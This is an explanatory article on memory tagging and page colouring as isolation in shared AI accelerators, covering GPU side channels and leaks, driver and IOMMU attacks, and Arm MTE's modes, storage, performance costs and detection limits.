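# Memory tagging and address-space colouring as hardware isolation in AI accelerators

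## What needs to be kept apart inside an AI accelerator?

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks faster than a central processor (CPU). Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). Phones usually carry a neural processing unit (NPU), which is smaller and does only neural-network work. One accelerator often runs programs for several users, called tenants, who have no reason to trust each other. Memory tagging and address-space colouring are two families of techniques for keeping apart the data of different tenants or the separate objects inside one tenant's program.

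Operators share accelerators because a single workload rarely fills one. In *sNPU* (2024), a design for a secure NPU, Feng, Feng and colleagues found that most of the machine-learning workloads they analysed on Google's TPU used less than half of its computing capacity. But tenants sharing hardware can disturb each other through common memory buses, caches and power supplies, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how providers host large language models. The survey also describes side channels, which leak information through timing or shared hardware state and let a malicious tenant reconstruct another's private prompts.

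### The path of one request

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the request goes to a serving program, such as the open-source vLLM, which runs on the host machine's CPU. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, the host program then copies the input into the GPU's memory, starts a function called a kernel on the GPU, and waits for the result. A kernel runs across many threads at once, often millions. Producing a single word of the answer takes many kernels.

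The serving program reaches the GPU only through the vendor's runtime library and driver. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the driver's privileged part, which runs on the host with the operating system's rights, allocates GPU memory and sets limits on each process's use of it. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) points out that tenants in separate containers (packaged programs on one operating system) share this driver. One tenant can therefore call the same driver code as another and exploit any bug in it. It can also time the driver's responses to infer what its neighbour is doing.

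The request's data then sits in the GPU's main memory, which NVIDIA calls global memory because every computing unit on the GPU can reach it. The B200 GPU has up to 180 GB, according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, and NVIDIA says the newer Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB. This memory holds the model's weights, the user's prompt in numerical form and intermediate results from the conversation so far, alongside the same kinds of data for other tenants. One tenant normally cannot access another's data, but it may find data that an earlier program left behind. Lin and colleagues list attacks that recovered web pages and model outputs from uncleared GPU memory.

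The level-2 cache is a smaller, faster store for recently used data that sits between main memory and the computing units. On NVIDIA's GB200 it holds 126 MB, and all the computing units share it. A tenant cannot directly read a neighbour's cached data, but its own data competes for the same space. It can fill part of the cache, wait, and then time its own reads. Slow reads show where the neighbour's data has pushed its own out, and the tenant can use that pattern to infer something about the neighbour's memory use.

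The scratchpad is fast on-chip memory that the program manages itself. NVIDIA calls it "shared memory" because a group of threads in one kernel shares it, while other vendors often call it "local memory". On NVIDIA's B200, each computing unit, called a streaming multiprocessor, has up to 228 KB of it. A kernel copies a piece of a matrix into the scratchpad, works on it, and writes the result back to main memory. Programs address a scratchpad by position, so the access checks on main memory do not cover it.

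Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that an attacker's process could listen in on another user's conversation with a language model by reading data that the user's kernels had left in the scratchpad. The attack leaked about 5.5 MB per GPU invocation on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists AMD, Apple and Qualcomm platforms as affected. Trail of Bits did not find the problem on the NVIDIA devices it tested.

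How much of this one tenant can reach depends on how the tenants share the GPU. With time-slicing, they take turns. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several processes' kernels at the same time, and according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, those kernels may run on the same multiprocessor. MPS gives each process its own address space, but a fatal fault in one process still brings down every other MPS client on that GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) separates tenants further by dividing one GPU into hardware partitions. According to *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), each partition has its own memory capacity and its own part of the level-2 cache.

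### Page tables and the IOMMU

The baseline protection on GPUs, as on CPUs, is virtual memory. Programs use virtual addresses, and for each access the GPU's memory management unit looks up the physical location of the data in a page table. Every process has its own table. If the table has no entry for an address, the access fails, so a process cannot reach a physical page that the driver has not mapped for it. Each entry also has a few permission bits, such as one that makes the page read-only.

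Before the Volta generation, NVIDIA GPUs did not keep separate tables for MPS processes. Another edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that these processes all drew their memory from different parts of one address space, so a kernel that wrote out of range could change another process's data without triggering an error.

Separate tables fixed that, but they work in units of whole pages. Lin and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver uses 2 MB pages for ordinary GPU allocations, although the hardware also supports 64 KB and 4 KB pages. A 2 MB page can hold thousands of small objects, all covered by one set of permissions. When a program writes past the end of one object into the next, the lookup usually succeeds because both objects are on pages the program may write to. The table stops the write only if it reaches an unmapped page.

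Page tables don't prevent contention either. When two tenants compete for space in the level-2 cache, each reads its own data at addresses it is allowed to use, so there is no forbidden access to block. Even stronger partitions can leave some hardware shared. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that MIG partitions on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip share a pool of counters that track memory use, and that one partition can detect another's activity through this pool.

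A second unit, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), protects the host's memory, which a GPU can read and write directly without the CPU. The IOMMU translates and restricts those accesses. According to Microsoft's *IOMMU-based GPU isolation*, Windows gives the GPU logical addresses instead of physical ones, and the GPU cannot reach memory through an address that has no valid translation. Windows creates one set of translations for each graphics adapter. This protects the host from the GPU but does not separate two processes that use the same GPU.

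The IOMMU is also less of a barrier in practice than its description suggests. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* recommends a "passthrough" mode for the company's Instinct accelerators, in which the IOMMU does not remap memory accesses. On NPUs that share a chip with the CPU, translation can reduce performance by 15% to 20% in real applications, according to Feng and colleagues, which gives designers a reason to look for a mechanism with less overhead.

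Lin and colleagues got past an IOMMU that was switched on. They first took control of an NVIDIA RTX A6000's memory by flipping bits in its page tables, which NVIDIA keeps in that same memory. They then had the GPU write false values into buffers on the host. The IOMMU allowed these writes because the driver legitimately lets the GPU write to those buffers. The driver trusted the values, which gave the attackers full control of the host. The attack works only with error correction off, which was the default for such GPUs at two cloud providers.

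### Spatial and temporal errors

The mistakes that page tables miss inside a process fall into two classes. A spatial error is an access outside the bounds of the object that a pointer was meant for. The buffer overflow is the best-known case:

```
scores = allocate(4 numbers)
key    = allocate(4 numbers)   # lies directly after scores
n      = length stated in the request   # the attacker sends 6
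for i = 0 to n - 1:
    scores[i] = request[i]     # i = 4 and i = 5 overwrite key
```

A temporal error is an access to an object after its lifetime has ended. In a use-after-free, the program releases a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it:

```
a = allocate(64 bytes)         # holds Alice's prompt
free(a)                        # the program keeps the pointer a
b = allocate(64 bytes)         # the allocator reuses the same block
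copy Bob's prompt into b
send the contents of a to Alice   # Alice receives Bob's prompt
```

Alice and Bob use the same server here, so at the level of the page table there is only one process, reading its own memory.

Both errors come from languages such as C and C++, which leave bounds and lifetimes to the programmer. GPU code is mostly written in extensions of these languages. *CHERI-SIMT report* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that trace around 70% of security vulnerabilities in major software projects to memory errors. For GPUs, it cites a search of 175 applications from standard benchmark suites that found 13 buffer overflows. That is a modest number, and benchmarks are not production software, but other researchers have used overflows on GPUs to corrupt data and run their own code.

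### Three attackers

An attacker who can only send input has the least power and looks for a request that triggers a bug in a non-malicious program. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes a case in vLLM. The server accepted prompts that the user had already converted to numbers, and it loaded them without proper validation. PyTorch, which vLLM uses, had by default stopped checking the integrity of sparse tensors, a compact format that stores mainly the non-zero entries of an array. When the server expanded a maliciously crafted sparse tensor to full size, it wrote outside the intended buffer. This crashed the server and potentially let the attacker run code on it. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1 as affected.

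A hostile tenant rents part of the accelerator and runs its own kernels there, so it does not need a bug in anyone else's program. It can use whatever instructions and pointer values it likes and time its own accesses as often as it wants. *SoK*, a 2026 review of 51 secure accelerator designs by Wang, Huang and colleagues, calls this an "evil task" that runs beside the victim's. Someone who sends malicious input can gain the same freedom, inside the victim's own process, if a crafted request lets them run code.

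A hostile operating system or cloud operator is a stronger attacker still, because it controls the driver and, through the driver, the page tables. Wang and colleagues describe how such an attacker can read or replace a task's data while it waits in host memory, redirect the accelerator to the wrong buffers, or change the control registers of a running device. These attacks are harder on an accelerator with its own memory, such as a large NVIDIA GPU, than on one that shares main memory with the CPU, as in most phones. An operator with physical access can also tap the connection between CPU and accelerator. The usual protection against this attacker is an enclave, a program or virtual machine that the hardware shields even from the operating system. Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 42 rely on enclave support in the CPU. The other nine put the protection elsewhere, for example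 in the accelerator's own hardware.

### Tags, owner labels and page colours

Memory tagging checks that a pointer matches the memory it points to. The hardware stores a small label, the memory tag, for each small block of memory, and the pointer carries its own tag in its unused upper bits. An access succeeds only if the two tags are equal. In Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a CPU feature, each tag is 4 bits and each block, or granule, is 16 bytes. Suppose `scores` has tag 3 and `key` has tag 9 in the overflow above. The pointer to `scores` also has tag 3, so the write to `scores[4]` fails because it reaches memory with tag 9. If the allocator changes the tag whenever it frees a block, the access through the stale pointer in the other example fails too. But the pointer's tag is ordinary data, so a malicious program can try to change it.

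An owner label identifies the process, tenant or security domain that a piece of memory belongs to. Each request carries a similar mark, and hardware checks that the two match. Trusted hardware or firmware must set the request's mark so that the requesting program cannot choose it. Feng and colleagues describe a coarse version already on the market, a smartphone vendor's NPU in which one extra bit marks the whole unit as secure or not secure, so secure and ordinary tasks cannot use it at the same time. Labels on memory are usually coarse as well. Among the checks that Wang and colleagues compare, Arm's TZASC works on regions of at least 32 KB and its newer GPC on pages of 4 KB. An owner label would not stop the overflow from `scores` into `key`, because both have the same owner.

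Page colouring controls where data is placed. The physical address of a page determines which part of a cache its contents can occupy, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. If the system gives one tenant only "red" pages and another only "blue" ones, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. The same idea works for memory channels, the separate paths to the memory chips. No hardware compares colours when a program reads or writes, so a tenant that somehow obtained a mapping to a neighbour's page could still read it.

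The phrase "address-space colouring" has no single standard meaning, and some writers use "colouring" for memory tagging itself. Here the phrase covers owner labels and page colouring, which are named separately from now on because they do very different things. The table assesses the mechanisms, and the baseline they add to, against the three attackers.

| Mechanism | Malicious input to an honest program | Hostile tenant running its own code | Hostile operating system or operator |
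|---|---|---|---|
| Page tables and IOMMU (baseline) | Miss most errors inside a process, but limit the damage to that process | Block direct access to other tenants' main memory; do not stop cache contention or scratchpad leftovers | Little protection: the attacker controls the tables |
| Memory tags | Catch many spatial and temporal errors | Weak alone: the attacker's code can choose its pointer tags | No protection if the operating system can set the tags |
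| Owner labels | Miss errors among one owner's objects; limit the damage to that owner | Block direct access if each tenant has its own label | Block direct access if trusted hardware or firmware sets the labels |
| Page colouring | No protection | Reduces contention in the caches or channels it divides; blocks no direct access | No protection: the attacker controls placement |

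## How does Arm's Memory Tagging Extension check an access, and what does it cost?

In an AI server with a suitable Arm CPU, MTE can check memory accesses by the serving program and the driver on the host, but not by GPU kernels. Several companies have shipped MTE, and researchers have measured its overhead on real chips, so designers of tagged accelerator memory can learn from it what they would have to build and what overhead to expect.

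### One allocation and one access

If each of the four numbers in the array `scores` from the overflow example takes up 4 bytes, the array fills exactly one 16-byte granule. The page that holds it first needs a page-table attribute that *Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in AArch64 Linux* (Frascino and Marinas, 2020) calls "Normal-Tagged". A program requests this attribute by adding the `PROT_MTE` flag when it asks Linux for memory. In the original version of MTE, the processor does not check accesses to pages without the attribute.

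The allocator, the library code that hands out memory to the rest of the program, then does the following:

```
p = address of 16 free bytes     # 0x00007f2010004000
p = IRG(p)                       # inserts a random tag, here 3:
                                 # 0x03007f2010004000
STG(p)                           # stores tag 3 for the granule at p
return p                         # the program keeps p as "scores"
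```

IRG ("insert random tag") picks one of the 16 possible values and puts it in the pointer. STG ("store allocation tag") writes the same value to the granule's memory tag, and LDG reads a granule's tag back. The pointer tag occupies bits 56 to 59, which is the second hexadecimal digit in the example. Arm processors can leave the top byte of a pointer out of address translation, so the tag does not change which location the pointer refers to. An object larger than one granule needs the same tag on every granule it covers, so Alice's 64-byte prompt needs it on four granules.

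Now the faulty loop writes to `scores[4]`, 16 bytes after the start of the array, at `0x03007f2010004010`. The processor compares the pointer's tag, 3, with the tag stored for `key`, 9, and finds a mismatch. It makes the same comparison on every load and store to tagged memory. A tag has only 16 possible values, so two random tags will sometimes match, and the check then misses the error.

Most programs need no new code to use MTE. According to Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors*, a developer has to at most relink the program with an allocator that supports tags. glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, has included such an allocator since version 2.33, and an environment variable switches it on.

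Inside the processor, the memory tag travels with the data. A cache line, the unit in which caches hold memory, is usually 64 bytes long and covers four granules, which have 16 bits of tags in total. Chips with MTE therefore extend each line from 64 to 66 bytes. AmpereOne, a server processor from Ampere Computing, compares the tags when it looks up the line in its cache, at the same time as it translates the address and does the ordinary permission check. Kaushik and colleagues, who are Ampere engineers, found that this adds almost no overhead to a load.

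A store is harder to check. Normally the processor puts the new value in a queue, the store buffer, and writes it to memory later, so it can move on without fetching the old contents of the line. For a mismatch to stop the store, however, the processor must first have the memory tag, and because tags are transferred with data, it has to fetch the whole line. Most of the performance problems described below come from this change or from the extra tracking that tag checks require.

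### Immediate and delayed reports

MTE has three modes, which differ in what happens after a mismatch. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, list which modes each of the main chips supports:

| Mode | Mismatched load | Mismatched store | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Stopped | Stopped | Google Pixel 8 and 9, AmpereOne, Apple A19 and M5 |
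| Asynchronous | Completes, with a later report | Completes, with a later report | Google Pixel 8 and 9 |
| Asymmetric | Stopped | Completes, with a later report | Google Pixel 8 and 9 |

In synchronous mode, the processor raises an exception at the instruction that made the bad access. The write to `scores[4]` never takes effect, so `key` keeps its value, and the crash report points to the faulty line of code.

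In asynchronous mode, the write goes through and the processor only sets a flag in a register. By convention, the operating system checks this flag the next time the program makes a system call (a request to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data over the network) and raises a fault if the flag is set. Until then, the program keeps running with a corrupted `key`. An attacker can use that time to overwrite more memory or make the program act on the false value.

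The interval's usefulness to an attacker depends on what the attacker can do without a system call. In the use-after-free example, the program reads Bob's prompt through the stale pointer and then has to make a system call to send it to Alice. The operating system detects the flag at that point and can stop the prompt from leaving the machine. Noh and colleagues say more generally that a delayed report still comes before any externally visible effect, except through side channels and shared memory. The shared-memory exception is serious for a program that shares buffers with other processes, because it can pass stolen or corrupted data through those buffers without a system call.

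*Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Apple's description of its own tagging system, calls the delay a race window for attackers and says that Apple would not build a mode that allows it. Kaushik and colleagues come to the same conclusion for cloud servers. Many tenants can share a chip, because one AmpereOne processor has up to 192 cores and more than 90% of virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud use a single core. An attacker who breaks out of one virtual machine into the software that manages them all could reach every other tenant, and a report that arrives after the break-out is of limited use.

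The asymmetric mode is a compromise that stops bad loads immediately and reports bad stores later. It would prevent the program from reading Bob's prompt through the stale pointer but would let the loop overwrite `key`. Noh and colleagues consider this a poor choice for security because memory corruption usually comes from stores.

In asynchronous mode, the operating system receives a delayed report that a mismatch happened, but the report doesn't identify the instruction that caused it. This makes the mode less useful for finding bugs and for working out whether a crash was an accident or an attempted attack.

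### From SPARC to x86

MTE builds on Application Data Integrity (ADI), a feature of the SPARC M7 server processor. ADI also used 4-bit tags, but each covered 64 bytes, four times the size of MTE's 16-byte granule. Larger granules need fewer tags, so ADI's tags took up less than 1% of the combined space for data and tags. But two objects with different tags cannot share a granule, so a 20-byte object occupies 64 bytes under ADI and 32 under MTE. A program with millions of small objects therefore wastes a lot of memory under ADI.

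Arm introduced MTE in 2018, and the first phones to support it, Google's Pixel 8 and Pixel 8 Pro, came out in October 2023. Google left it off by default but let developers turn it on. AmpereOne followed in 2024 as the first data-centre processor with MTE. In September 2025 Apple launched the iPhone 17, whose A19 chip always checks tags in the operating system's kernel and in more than 70 system processes. Apple has since extended this protection to computers with the M5 chip.

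Apple's chips use Enhanced MTE, a revised version that Apple developed with Arm and Arm published in 2022. The original version does not check accesses to untagged memory, which usually includes global variables. If an attacker makes the program write far beyond the end of `scores` and the write lands on another tagged object, the tags will probably differ and the check will catch it. But the hardware does not check a write that lands on an untagged global variable, such as one that determines whether a user has administrator rights. Apple explains that under Enhanced MTE, reaching untagged memory from a tagged region requires knowing that region's tag. This makes it much harder to use an overflow in a tagged object to gain control of an untagged one.

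Apple, however, tags only small objects. Its allocators already group objects by type and keep the groups on separate pages. Since a page on an iPhone is 16 KB, this works well for large objects but can't separate small ones of the same type from each other. Tagging only the small objects reduces the number of checks the hardware has to make. Apple says it still devoted CPU area, CPU speed and memory to the feature, but gives no figures. It also added protections to keep the tags secret, because the whole scheme depends on their secrecy.

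Intel and AMD are still developing memory tagging for x86 processors, the kind found in most servers, through a common set of instructions code-named ChkTag. In *ChkTag*, Intel's announcement of the project, Evangelista says that software will be able to choose for each instruction whether to check the access. MTE doesn't offer such fine control. ChkTag would also load its tags from virtual memory, which the system can often provide only when a program needs it. This could avoid reserving space for every possible tag in advance.

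OSnews reported in October 2025 that ChkTag was unfinished and that chips supporting it had no release date. In 2026 Phoronix reported that Intel had started adapting Linux's support for unused pointer bits to prepare for ChkTag on "future processors". No processor with ChkTag appears to be on sale as of December 2026, and it is unclear whether Intel and AMD have published a full specification. An operator who wants hardware memory tagging on the host side of an AI server today therefore needs an Arm CPU whose maker included MTE.

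### Where the tags are kept

Arm defines how tags behave but leaves it to each chipmaker to decide where to store them. The amount of space is the same in any case. A granule contains 16 × 8 = 128 bits of data and needs 4 more for its tag, so the tags' share of the total is:

4 / (128 + 4) = 3.03%

Arm's reference design, which the Pixel phones appear to follow, reserves this share of main memory for tags. The system has to reserve space at startup for the tags of all its memory, because it cannot predict which pages programs will tag. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory that stored tags the same way would lose about 2.4 GB, enough for 1.2 billion 16-bit model weights. A server with 512 GB, as in Ampere's tests, would lose about 15.5 GB.

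Kaushik and colleagues regard this as too expensive for cloud providers, who sell memory by the gigabyte. They cite Meta figures showing that memory rose from 15% of a server platform's cost in its first generation to 35% in its sixth. A reserved region also slows memory access. When the data is not in the cache, the processor has to read the data and the tags separately, and the extra traffic uses up memory bandwidth.

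AmpereOne avoids both overheads by storing tags in the bits that server memory provides for error-correcting code (ECC). Only the memory controller can use these bits, so programs lose no capacity. The bits are stored beside the data, so the controller receives data and tag in a single read. ADI stored its tags in a similar way, and researchers have proposed the same for GPUs.

Ampere's method of keeping enough bits for error correction depends on the type of error-correcting code. The simpler type protects each 64-bit word of data with 8 check bits, so two words have 16 check bits between them. Ampere instead treats the two words as one 128-bit word, which needs only 9 check bits. That leaves room for the 4-bit tag, and Kaushik and colleagues say that memory reliability does not suffer.

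Ampere's stronger code can repair larger faults in a memory chip, but it normally uses all 16 bytes of ECC that accompany each 64 bytes of data. With MTE on, it has only 14 of those bytes available. According to Kaushik and colleagues, it still detects every fault and corrects all those they call bounded, but it corrects only 99.98% of the unbounded ones. This loss of error correction is small but matters in a data centre with a very large number of memory modules, and the engineers think a better code could reduce it further.

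Storing tags beside the data, in the ECC bits, also complicates some writes. When a program that doesn't use tags replaces a whole cache line, the controller has to read the old line first and write its tags back with the new data, a step that a reserved tag region makes unnecessary. The controller has to do this even if the program's page table marks the page as untagged, because another process may have mapped the same physical page with tagging on.

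The same problem affects GPUs and other devices that write directly to the host's memory. These devices don't handle tags, and preserving the tags when they write could require an extra read for every line. Ampere chose not to support tag preservation for device writes. Software on AmpereOne must either keep tagged memory away from devices or save and restore the tags around each transfer. In an AI server, the buffers through which the host and the GPU exchange data are therefore likely to be untagged. Lin and colleagues corrupted these buffers to take over the host, so on this chip MTE would probably not have covered the memory where that attack began.

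### Slowdowns on five kinds of core

Noh and colleagues measured MTE on the three types of core in the Pixel 8 and Pixel 9 and on AmpereOne, and made preliminary measurements on Apple's M5. Their main test was SPEC CPU, a standard set of demanding programs, including a compiler, a video encoder and a search tool for biological sequences. They ran each program with and without tags on its heap, the part of memory the allocator manages.

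The table gives their results for SPEC 2006. A slowdown of 1.10 means a program took 10% longer with MTE. Each cell shows the geometric mean slowdown, an average suited to ratios, followed in brackets by the slowdown of the worst program.

| Core | Synchronous | Asymmetric | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8 Performance (fastest) | 1.56 (6.64) | 1.10 (1.29) | 1.08 (1.21) |
| Pixel 8 Big | 1.23 (1.83) | 1.17 (1.81) | 1.18 (1.82) |
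| Pixel 8 Little (slowest) | 1.14 (1.32) | 1.08 (1.22) | 1.08 (1.22) |
| AmpereOne | 1.10 (1.43) | Not supported | Not supported |

On the 2017 edition, the mean slowdown in synchronous mode was 1.03 on AmpereOne and 1.02 on the M5. The phones do not have enough memory to run this edition, so the M5's 1.02 is not directly comparable with the Pixel's 1.56. AmpereOne ran both editions and slowed down much less on the newer one. Noh and colleagues tested the M5 with an allocator that tagged every object, whereas Apple's tags only small ones, so a Mac user may see a different slowdown.

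The slowdown for individual programs can be far from the average. On the Pixel's Performance core, the sequence-search program took 6.64 times as long in synchronous mode, while a program that plays the board game Go took 4% longer. The mean is therefore a poor guide to whether to switch MTE on for a particular program. Noh and colleagues traced the worst cases to several separate causes.

Fast processors normally start many instructions before they know whether earlier ones will succeed, but in synchronous mode the Pixel's Performance core makes each store to tagged memory wait until the previous one has passed its tag check. Noh and colleagues confirmed this with a short loop that did little except write to one address. Turning MTE on made the loop 7.4 times slower. With MTE off, adding an instruction that forces stores to happen one after another made it 6.2 times slower. Adding that instruction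 with MTE on made no further difference, which suggests that synchronous mode already had the same effect.

The sequence-search program and the video encoder, which both contain tight loops with stores, slowed down the most. The Pixel's Big core ran the same two programs with slowdowns of only 1.01 and 1.08, so the larger slowdowns come from one core's design and are not inherent in synchronous checks.

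The Big core has a different weakness, which asynchronous mode does not avoid. A processor keeps track of memory accesses that have started but not finished, and with MTE it must also track their tag checks. The Big core has too little capacity for unfinished checks, and when that runs out, further accesses have to wait, even if nothing depends on the result of the check.

To reproduce the effect, the team wrote a program that visits a chain of small arrays scattered across memory. MTE made little difference when the data fitted in the phone's 8 MB last-level cache. With more data, MTE made the program take up to about 1.5 times as long when it read each array in steps of 4 bytes, and three times as long or more in steps of 128 bytes. The larger steps skip whole cache lines, so almost every read has to go to main memory for both data and tag. The compiler in SPEC 2006 has a similar mix of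 scattered and regular accesses, and it took about 1.8 times as long in all three modes.

Noh and colleagues could not inspect the internals of Arm's design, so they do not know exactly which structure fills up. But the Performance core did not show the problem in asynchronous mode, which they take as evidence that designers can fix it.

When a program writes a value and reads it again soon afterwards, the processor can pass the value on directly from the store buffer, which is called store-to-load forwarding. With MTE, the processor must first check that the store and the load carry the same tag. On AmpereOne, forwarding often failed even when the tags matched. This slowed the sequence-search program by a factor of 1.43 and jacobi-2d, a small numerical program, by a factor of 8.8, which is worse than any slowdown in the table.

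The researchers tested this explanation by switching forwarding off and comparing the programs with and without MTE again. The slowdown of the sequence search fell below 1%, and the mean for SPEC 2006 dropped from 1.10 to 1.05, so the interaction with forwarding caused about half of the average overhead. These results do not show that AmpereOne runs faster without forwarding, since both sides of the new comparison lacked it. Ampere confirmed the fault and said its next generation of cores corrects it.

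Besides the time spent on checks, a program also spends time tagging memory before using it, which becomes noticeable with large objects. One run of the compiler in SPEC 2017 slowed down by a factor of 1.25 on AmpereOne and 1.29 on the M5. When Noh and colleagues tagged only objects smaller than 32 KB, the figures fell to 1.17 and 1.08. Several production allocators already use a similar size limit for tagging. They put an unmapped page after each larger object, so that the page table stops an overflow that reaches that page.

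The operating system can also slow programs down. Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory for web servers, slowed down by a factor of up to 1.40 on AmpereOne, even when it did not use tags itself and MTE was only enabled for its process. Linux had configured the processor not to report mismatches in the kernel's own memory, on the assumption that this would also stop the checks. It did on the Pixels, but AmpereOne kept checking and ignored the results. Arm's specification allows both behaviours. Correcting the kernel reduced the slowdown to a factor of less than 1.05.

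Noh and colleagues also timed uses of MTE other than finding bugs. Recording which memory a program touches was roughly two to three times faster with tags than with the usual method of changing page permissions. In Firefox, they used tags to stop an untrusted component from changing data that the browser had already checked. On most cores, this was up to 8.7% faster than copying the data to a safe place, but it was slower on the Pixel's Performance core. They found no clear speed advantage over existing software methods for sandboxing untrusted code.

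### Ampere's own figures

Kaushik and colleagues report that MTE on AmpereOne reduces performance by a single-digit percentage across a broad range of data-centre programs. On SPEC, Ampere measured a 7.6% drop in performance, a slowdown factor of about 1.08. This is worse than the mean of 1.03 that Noh and colleagues found on the same edition of SPEC.

Noh and colleagues ran the suite's programs one copy at a time on a core fixed at 2.6 GHz. Ampere ran 192 copies at once, one on each core of a 3.2 GHz processor, to imitate a fully occupied cloud server, in which all cores compete for memory.

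The compiler slowed by a factor of 1.03 to 1.25 in the single-copy tests, depending on the version and the input. With 192 copies it lost 30% of its performance, equivalent to a slowdown of 1.43. A program that processes XML documents lost 14.5%. These two programs strongly influenced the average. The Go-playing program in the 2017 edition lost less than 2%.

Kaushik and colleagues attribute most of this to software. The compiler creates and discards huge numbers of small objects, and the allocator has to write tags each time. When the compiler enlarges an object and has to move it, the allocator must clear the tags at the old location and write new ones at the new location. The compiler executed 7.3% more instructions with tags.

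Tagging also changed how the allocator obtained memory from Linux. Without tags, the compiler made 32,142 calls to `brk`, a fast call that extends the program's existing heap. `brk` does not set up pages for MTE, so with tags on, glibc instead made 28,313 calls to `mmap`, which is slower. The compiler also tends to reserve large areas and use only part of them. Linux normally provides physical memory when the program first writes to it, but the tagging allocator writes tags to the entire area at once, which forces Linux to provide all of it. With 192 identical copies running, every core reaches this stage at about the same time.

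This explanation is plausible, and it agrees with what Noh and colleagues saw when they stopped tagging large objects. Ampere has an interest in blaming software rather than its own chip, but it also reports the same hardware problem with store-to-load forwarding, and adds that tag reads compete with other reads for access to the fastest cache. The two papers are not entirely independent, since the Ampere engineer Mahesh Madhav is an author of both.

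The set-up also explains much of the difference between results for server programs. Noh and colleagues first ran the servers and the programs sending them requests on the same machine, which removes network delays and makes extra CPU work easier to see. After they corrected the kernel, slowdown factors were below 1.13. When they sent the requests from a separate machine, they found no significant difference for Memcached or the web server Nginx. Ampere also used separate machines to send requests to all its server programs except the database MySQL. Turning on tag checks made no measurable difference to Memcached, the data store Redis or the database PostgreSQL, but MySQL lost 3.6% of its performance and video conversion lost 5.1%. Nginx became 2.2% faster, apparently because fetching cache lines early for tag checks also brought in data that the program soon needed.

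Ampere's Redis comparison leaves out any speed an operator might lose by switching allocators to get tags. Redis normally uses the jemalloc allocator, which does not support tags, so the engineers used glibc's allocator both with and without MTE. In Ampere's tests without tag checks, the SPEC programs ran 5.9% faster on average with jemalloc than with glibc, and the XML program ran 36% faster.

The single-digit figures also cover only the slowdown when a program starts using MTE on a machine where it is already enabled. The operator must first turn MTE on in the hardware, which affects every tenant on the machine. The chip must then preserve tags on every write, so even programs that never use them can slow down. Ampere measured losses of 1% to 6% for most of the programs affected, although Memcached gained about 7%. Converting videos for on-demand viewing lost 5.7% when MTE was turned on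 in the hardware and another 5.1% when the program began to check tags, or about 10.5% in total. A neighbour running the same work without tags would still lose the first 5.7%.

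## Which memory-safety bugs do tags catch?

Some bugs always cause a tag mismatch, others usually do, and some never do because the program reaches the wrong data through a pointer whose tag matches. Which bugs fall into each group depends largely on how the allocator chooses tags and when it changes them.

### Overflows

Suppose a program asks for a 40-byte buffer. It takes up three granules, or 48 bytes, all with the same tag, say 4:

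```
bytes  1 to 40    tag 4     the buffer
bytes 41 to 48    tag 4     unused rest of the third granule
bytes 49 to 64    tag 11    start of the next object
```

An access to bytes 41 to 48 passes the tag check even though those bytes are outside the buffer, but an access to byte 49 fails because that byte belongs to the next object, which has a different tag.

Only some allocators ensure that neighbouring objects have different tags. According to *Sticky Tags* (Gorter, Kroes and colleagues, 2024), Android's default allocator, Scudo, can alternate between odd and even tags so that two neighbours never match. An overflow that moves forward byte by byte then always fails when it reaches the next object. The tagging allocators in glibc, which Ampere used in its tests, and in the Chromium browser choose tags purely at random. With these, neighbours share a tag one time in 16, and the overflow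 runs into the next object undetected.

An out-of-bounds access can also jump past the adjacent object, such as when an attacker supplies an array index. The vLLM bug described earlier is probably of this kind, because a sparse tensor lists the position of each entry and the attacker wrote that list. With random tags, the check catches such a jump with probability 15/16, however far it goes. AddressSanitizer (ASan), a software testing tool, instead puts a forbidden zone around each object and can miss an access that lands beyond it. Serebryany, Stepanov and Tsyrklevich (2018), in *Hardware Memory Tagging makes C++ Memory-Safer*, listed detecting distant overflows among MTE's advantages over ASan.

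ASan does better than MTE on overflows that stay within the last granule, such as an access to byte 41 of the buffer. In *NANOTAG*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran both on a Pixel 8 with the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small faulty programs from the US standards institute NIST. MTE in synchronous mode caught 75.68% of 3,438 heap overflows, and ASan caught 98.66%. Most of the overflows that MTE missed stayed within the last granule. Larger programs also have room for such errors, since 86.57% of allocations in SPEC CPU 2017 had a size that was not a multiple of 16 bytes, which leaves unused bytes in the last granule.

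Researchers disagree about how much these misses matter. Gorter and colleagues regard an overflow into the gap as harmless because it can't change another object. In their Juliet tests, they counted all 69 heap overflows as stopped, although 13 caused no mismatch. Li and colleagues reply that the same bug may reach further with a different input, and that some allocators keep useful data in the gap. Gorter's count is more relevant to an operator who wants to stop attacks, if the allocator leaves the gap empty, but a developer looking for bugs before release would also want to know about the 13 that caused no mismatch.

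Whether MTE detects an overflow can depend on the length an attacker chooses. In CVE-2024-12084, a vulnerability in the file-copying program rsync, an attacker controls how many bytes rsync writes into a field at the end of a 40-byte structure. Li and colleagues chose a length of 24 bytes, which kept the overflow within the structure's last granule, so MTE did not detect it. A longer write past a single structure would have reached the next granule and probably failed the tag check.

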